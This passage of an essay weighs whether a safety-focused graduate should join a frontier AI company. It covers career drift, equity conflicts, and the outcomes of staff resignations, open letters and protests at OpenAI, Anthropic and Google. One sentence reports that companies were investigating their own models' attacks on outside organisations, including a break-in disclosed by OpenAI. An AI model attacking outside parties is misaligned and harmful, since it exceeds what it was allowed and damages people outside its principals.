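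No published study seems to have followed safety-minded recruits through several years at an AI company, so the nearest evidence comes from other settings. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people play the two sides of a lawsuit and predict what the judge would award. Those playing the plaintiff predicted more than those playing the defendant, although both had read the same documents and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The gap was much smaller when people learned their side only after reading the documents. Like the example of Rotblat's colleagues, this result is a reason for the graduate to decide, before she accepts an offer, what would make her leave.

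Statements employees made in September 2026 suggest that people inside these companies don't simply stop being afraid. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. When Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. Nolan (2026) quotes both men in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger also agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

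Drift could instead affect what people conclude from their fear. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but keep going because they think no rival would be as responsible. That belief may be true, but it is hard to test and makes a well-paid job look like a duty, so motivated reasoning would tend to protect it. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify continuing. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Coxon and Hubinger as judging the same argument differently.

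The public evidence also overrepresents people who kept their aims. Newspapers cover people who leave in protest, but not those who slowly lose interest in safety and move to a product team. To measure this drift, researchers would have to ask recruits about their beliefs and plans before they started and again a few years later, and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed being hired.

An example with invented numbers shows how much drift would matter. Suppose a researcher produces 1 unit of safety work a year at a non-profit and 1.5 at a company, where stronger models make her more productive. At the end of each year at the company, there is a 10% chance that she moves permanently to capability work. Over ten years she produces 10 units at the non-profit and an expected 9.8 at the company, before counting any harm from the capability work. Over three years she produces 3 units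 at the non-profit and an expected 4.1 at the company. A person who expects dangerous AI soon therefore has less reason to worry about slow drift, though she also has less time to notice it.

### Shares that make it costly to leave

Frontier companies pay employees partly in equity, meaning shares or the right to buy them. Employees usually earn it in stages, called vesting, and lose the unvested part if they leave. Suppose a recruit is offered $1.2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after a year, she gives up $900,000, or $2.7 million if the share price has tripled by then. The price may rise fastest when the company makes a breakthrough, which is also when she may have most reason to leave. 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should because of these "golden handcuffs".

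Equity can also distort her decisions while she stays. One safety researcher told the philosopher that people who help judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if they find it unsafe. The philosopher agreed that the conflict of interest was real but still planned to accept the equity, because he could donate some of it and because he valued the security and freedom it would give him and his family. He said he would keep thinking about it and might give it up later, especially if his influence over the company grew.

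An Anthropic employee replied that his equity hardly affected his decisions. He thought his friendships at work and his wish to keep a respected job biased him much more. Another participant pointed out that people don't always notice what influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. If he is right, giving up the shares would remove only a small part of his bias.

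Donating the money doesn't remove the conflict either. According to the same employee, Anthropic gives three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their equity. Somebody with $1 million in shares could donate $500,000, which the match would raise to $2 million, and keep the other $500,000. If the share price halved, she would lose $250,000 but her charities would lose $1 million. If she cares more about the charities than about her own wealth, she has an even stronger reason to want the company to succeed.

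A company could pay its safety evaluators the same total in cash, without equity. The philosopher considered this option and contrasted it with expecting safety staff to turn down equity for nothing in return, which could push talented people towards capability jobs. One commenter saw an advantage in safety staff owning shares, because colleagues may listen more to a warning from someone who would also lose money if the company acted on it. That could work inside a company, though outsiders would probably find evaluators without shares easier to trust.

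### What happened when employees left or protested?

The seven employees who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety, clearly caused the largest change of any departure. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's 2023 policy on when to develop and release more dangerous models influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The order of events makes this plausible, but governments were asking companies for safety policies at about the same time. The founders could have this effect only by becoming competitors, and people disagree about whether that lowered the risk.

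OpenAI's staff had their most obvious success in autumn 2023, in a dispute that many people thought had little to do with making AI safer. The non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, alleging that he had been dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman seemed willing to take them to Microsoft. He returned within days, and new directors replaced most of the board. The threat worked because so many people made it together and had somewhere else to work. The dispute also shows that employees' power can weaken a body meant to restrain the company. Many of the employees owned equity that would have lost value if OpenAI had collapsed.

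The safety staff who resigned the following spring had much less effect. OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was working on how to control systems smarter than people. The team had reportedly not received what OpenAI had promised, and several senior members left, citing a lack of support. One of them, Jan Leike, who had recommended machine learning PhDs in 2018, went to Anthropic. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The public learned from the resignations that the company had put less into safety than it had claimed, but the resignations don't seem to have won any more computing power for the work.

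A narrower complaint succeeded that May. OpenAI had used departing employees' equity to press them into signing agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. It abandoned the practice after the terms became public and caused an outcry. Former employees deserve part of the credit, because outsiders could hardly have objected to terms they didn't know about. The demand was also specific and embarrassing to refuse, and OpenAI could meet it without delaying any models.

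In July 2026, employees tried to influence governments as well as their employers. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this allowed so many people to sign, since they only had to agree that the tools might be needed.

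The wording also means that we can't infer from the number of signatures how many employees wanted a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

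OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and then paused some of their training in August. Nolan writes that they paused partly in response to the concerns behind the letter. But the companies were also investigating their own models' attacks on outside organisations. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed its models' break-in the week before the letter. The attacks alone could explain the pauses. OpenAI also started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

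Dario Amodei signed the letter, as did several other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so it is also misleading to think of it as staff putting pressure on their bosses. Amodei and Pachocki later proposed specific limits on AI development, the sort of mechanism the letter called for, but they had the power to do that without it. The letter probably made it easier for them by showing that many people at rival companies would listen.

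Coxon's resignation in September reached far more people. His post was viewed more than 115 million times, according to Mills. Coxon told Mills that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would vest. He could fairly say that he no longer gained from a rise in Anthropic's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He warned about what the pressure to race would lead to, but said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

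Coxon accepted that his departure would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI within a week. The timing suggests a connection, though Coxon can't have given him the idea, because Amodei had already signed the July letter. The clearest effect was on Coxon's colleagues Hubinger and Marks, who repeated his warning in public and kept their jobs. That is some evidence against the critic's claim that insiders get only one chance to speak, although both men are senior and were giving opinions rather than revealing secrets.

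More people left in October, including David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches. He wrote that the company's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), relaying a report by TechCrunch, says he objected to a trial-and-error method that guarantees regular failures, which get larger as systems improve. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures, and there is no sign yet that it changed course because of him. Robinson had been there for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. A newcomer may therefore gain seniority quickly, but colleagues who remember the company's earlier promises may soon leave.

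Employee protests can fail when management disagrees, as they did at Google over military work. About 600 employees signed a petition against classified contracts in April 2026, but Google still let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, said that managers had insisted there would be no such deal and had largely ignored his warnings. He left in June. NDTV's *'Ashamed To Work': Google DeepMind Employees Resign Over Pentagon AI Contracts* reports that the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October.

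Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that the staff's main worry is that Google can't see how the military uses its models or stop a particular use. Google says that it follows a consistent process for reviewing such contracts and that the contracts restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The petition and resignations haven't ended the deal. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, most of the petitioners had not threatened to leave together.

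DeepMind workers who sought union recognition in May asked for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects they morally object to. That right would let a researcher keep her job without doing work she thinks is wrong. Speaking out may be harder. In *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, Paul reports Kirsch's claim that Google's employment contracts forbid staff to criticise the company publicly. Liguori spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her contract. A graduate who plans to raise the alarm from inside would do well to check her contract for such restrictions before signing.
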